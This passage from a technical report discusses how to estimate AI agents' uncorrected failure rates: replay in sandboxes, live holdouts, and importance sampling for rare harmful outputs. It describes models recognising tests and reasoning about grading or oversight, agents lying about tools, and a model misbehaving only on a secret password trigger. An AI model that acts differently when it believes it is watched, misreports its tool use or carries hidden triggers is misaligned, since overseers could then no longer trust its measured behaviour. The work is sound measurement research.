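| A second copy of the model, when asked, classifies the conversation as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99–100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions being in an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–27% (alignment tests only) |
| The model's reasoning is about grading or oversight (metagaming) | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8–76% |

The classifier relied mostly on obvious features of the conventional tests, such as exam-style questions. Its mistakes on real conversations mainly involved users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

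These figures come from chats in which the model wrote only one reply. An agent working for hours in a sandbox has many more chances to notice something odd. Turning off a correction might itself be a clue if a command that the system has refused all day suddenly works.

### What replay inherits from the corrected system

Even a replay that no model can recognize may give a biased estimate of the uncorrected rate. The biases described here are inferences from how the methods work, and Williams and colleagues did not measure them.

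The recorded histories come from a system that people and software were already correcting. In the earlier example, where a session ends at the first caught attempt, the log contains only about 1,240 of the 3,000 attempts the model would make if left alone. A developer who replays a single step from every recorded point, with correction off, will find those 1,240 again, however realistic the sandbox is. Running each copy to the end of its task could recover the rest, but the further a copy runs, the more of its history is simulated.

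Replaying one step also misses effects on later steps, such as an agent retrying after a refusal or a cheat spreading to its teammates. Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. Extra turns may well add little in ordinary chats, but agents often react to what happened a few steps earlier.

The rates used to check the forecasts also reflect the safeguards' effects. Sheahan and Carroll say they measured both simulated and real rates with OpenAI's full set of safeguards on, so their results describe the deployed system rather than the model alone. The main study checked its forecasts against the same kind of production traffic. A match therefore shows that the method can predict how a model behaves with its safeguards. A developer could turn the safeguards off in the simulation, but it would have no real traffic without safeguards to check the result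 against.

A match between the forecast and the later rate wouldn't reveal the graders' mistakes either. If the graders miss half of all lies about tools, both figures will be half the true rate, and the forecast will look perfect. A realistic replay also leaves the model expecting oversight, so the replay estimates what would happen if the company quietly stopped correcting the model, but not what the model would do once it found out.

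A small live holdout could provide the missing check on the sandbox. Suppose the company replays every flagged act, records whether each does harm in the sandbox, and also lets a random share p of the acts proceed in real life. It can then estimate the total number of harms as

Σ rᵢ + Σ (hᵢ − rᵢ) / p

Here rᵢ is 1 if act i does harm in the replay and 0 if it doesn't, and hᵢ is defined the same way for real life. The first sum covers all the flagged acts, and the second covers only those that proceeded. The second sum is zero if the replays are always right, and otherwise it corrects the total on average.

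In the running example, suppose the replays give the wrong answer for 80 of the 800 attempts and the right one for every false alarm. Adding the replays to a 5% holdout lowers the standard error from 107 to 39. The company could instead keep the standard error at 107 and let only 0.7% of flagged acts proceed, which would allow about four harms instead of 30. Replay can therefore make a live experiment much smaller, but without any live cases, the company has to trust the sandbox's results.

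### Failures too rare to appear in a replay

A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. To study such failures, testers can sample risky cases more often and then give each one less weight, a method called importance sampling. If p(x) is the chance of case x in real use and q(x) is the chance that the tester draws it, the estimated failure rate from n tests is

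(1/n) Σ hᵢ × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

where hᵢ is 1 if test i fails and 0 otherwise. This resembles the weighting in a stratified audit, except that the tester can create as many cases as necessary.

Suppose one session in 1,000 involves deleting customer records, and the agent fails in 1% of these sessions and never in others. The overall failure rate is one in 100,000, so 10,000 ordinary tests will probably find nothing. If half of the 10,000 tests involve deletion, the tester should see about 50 failures. Deletion is 500 times as common in the tests as in real use, so the tester counts each failure as 1/500. The 50 failures then count as 0.1 failures in 10,000 tests, which is again one in 100,000.

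*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested ways to estimate how often a random input would make each of three tiny models produce one particular token, a word or part of a word. The true probabilities, known from more than four billion samples, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. With only 65,536 runs of the model, importance sampling did better than extrapolating from the model's internal activity, and both did better than plain sampling. But importance sampling requires finding some inputs that cause the failure, which could be practically impossible if a model misbehaves only when it sees a secret password.

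Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolated instead of reweighting. They measured how likely each test query was to produce the bad behavior, took the ten riskiest, and fitted a line showing how the highest risk grows with the number of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. They did not study what happens if users start asking different kinds of questions.

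A model's replies to the same query vary, so a query can produce a bad reply only very rarely. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave several small models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each once with its most likely reply. When it answered each request 10,000 times, with random variation, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

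To estimate such probabilities with fewer samples, they altered the model's internal activity to make harmful replies more common, then weighted each reply by how much less likely it was under the original model. This matched the brute-force results with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Rewording a request could change the estimate greatly, in one case raising a model's estimated chance of a harmful reply from five in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. An accurate estimate for one wording may therefore be a poor guide to the rate in real use.

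Importance sampling can be badly wrong if it makes only some kinds of failure common. Suppose a model fails in one way in 1 of every 100,000 replies and in another way in 9 of every 100,000. The altered model makes the first failure 1,000 times as common but leaves the second unchanged. A tester who draws 1,000 replies will see about ten failures of the first kind and has about a 90% chance of seeing none of the second. If none appear, the estimated total failure rate will be about 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the true rate, and the ten similar failures will make the estimate look precise.

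Two newer methods try to reduce this problem. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, partly reverse the effect of safety training until failures become common, then extrapolate back to the trained model. Of their 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. Plain reweighting was sometimes far off on longer pieces of code, which could fail in several ways. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, retrain a copy of the model to produce the failure, with a penalty for differing too much from the original. In the cases that were easiest to verify, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for events rarer than one in ten million, but about one estimate in 20 was off by a factor of roughly 16 or more.

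These researchers all worked with fairly short replies. In a long agent session, the weight is the product of one ratio per token, so small differences multiply. If the original model is 1% more likely than the altered one to produce each of 1,000 tokens, the session's weight is about 21,000.

For agents, it may therefore be easier to oversample risky sessions than to alter the model. Williams and colleagues suggest something similar for future deployment simulations. A company could replay sessions that involve access permissions or customer records 100 times as often as others, and count each one as a hundredth of a session. The sessions must come from real traffic for the result to describe real use. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, generate their prompts artificially and warn that their probabilities do not estimate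 how often a behavior occurs in deployment. Oversampling risky sessions still wouldn't find a failure that depends on the model making a very unusual choice in an ordinary session.
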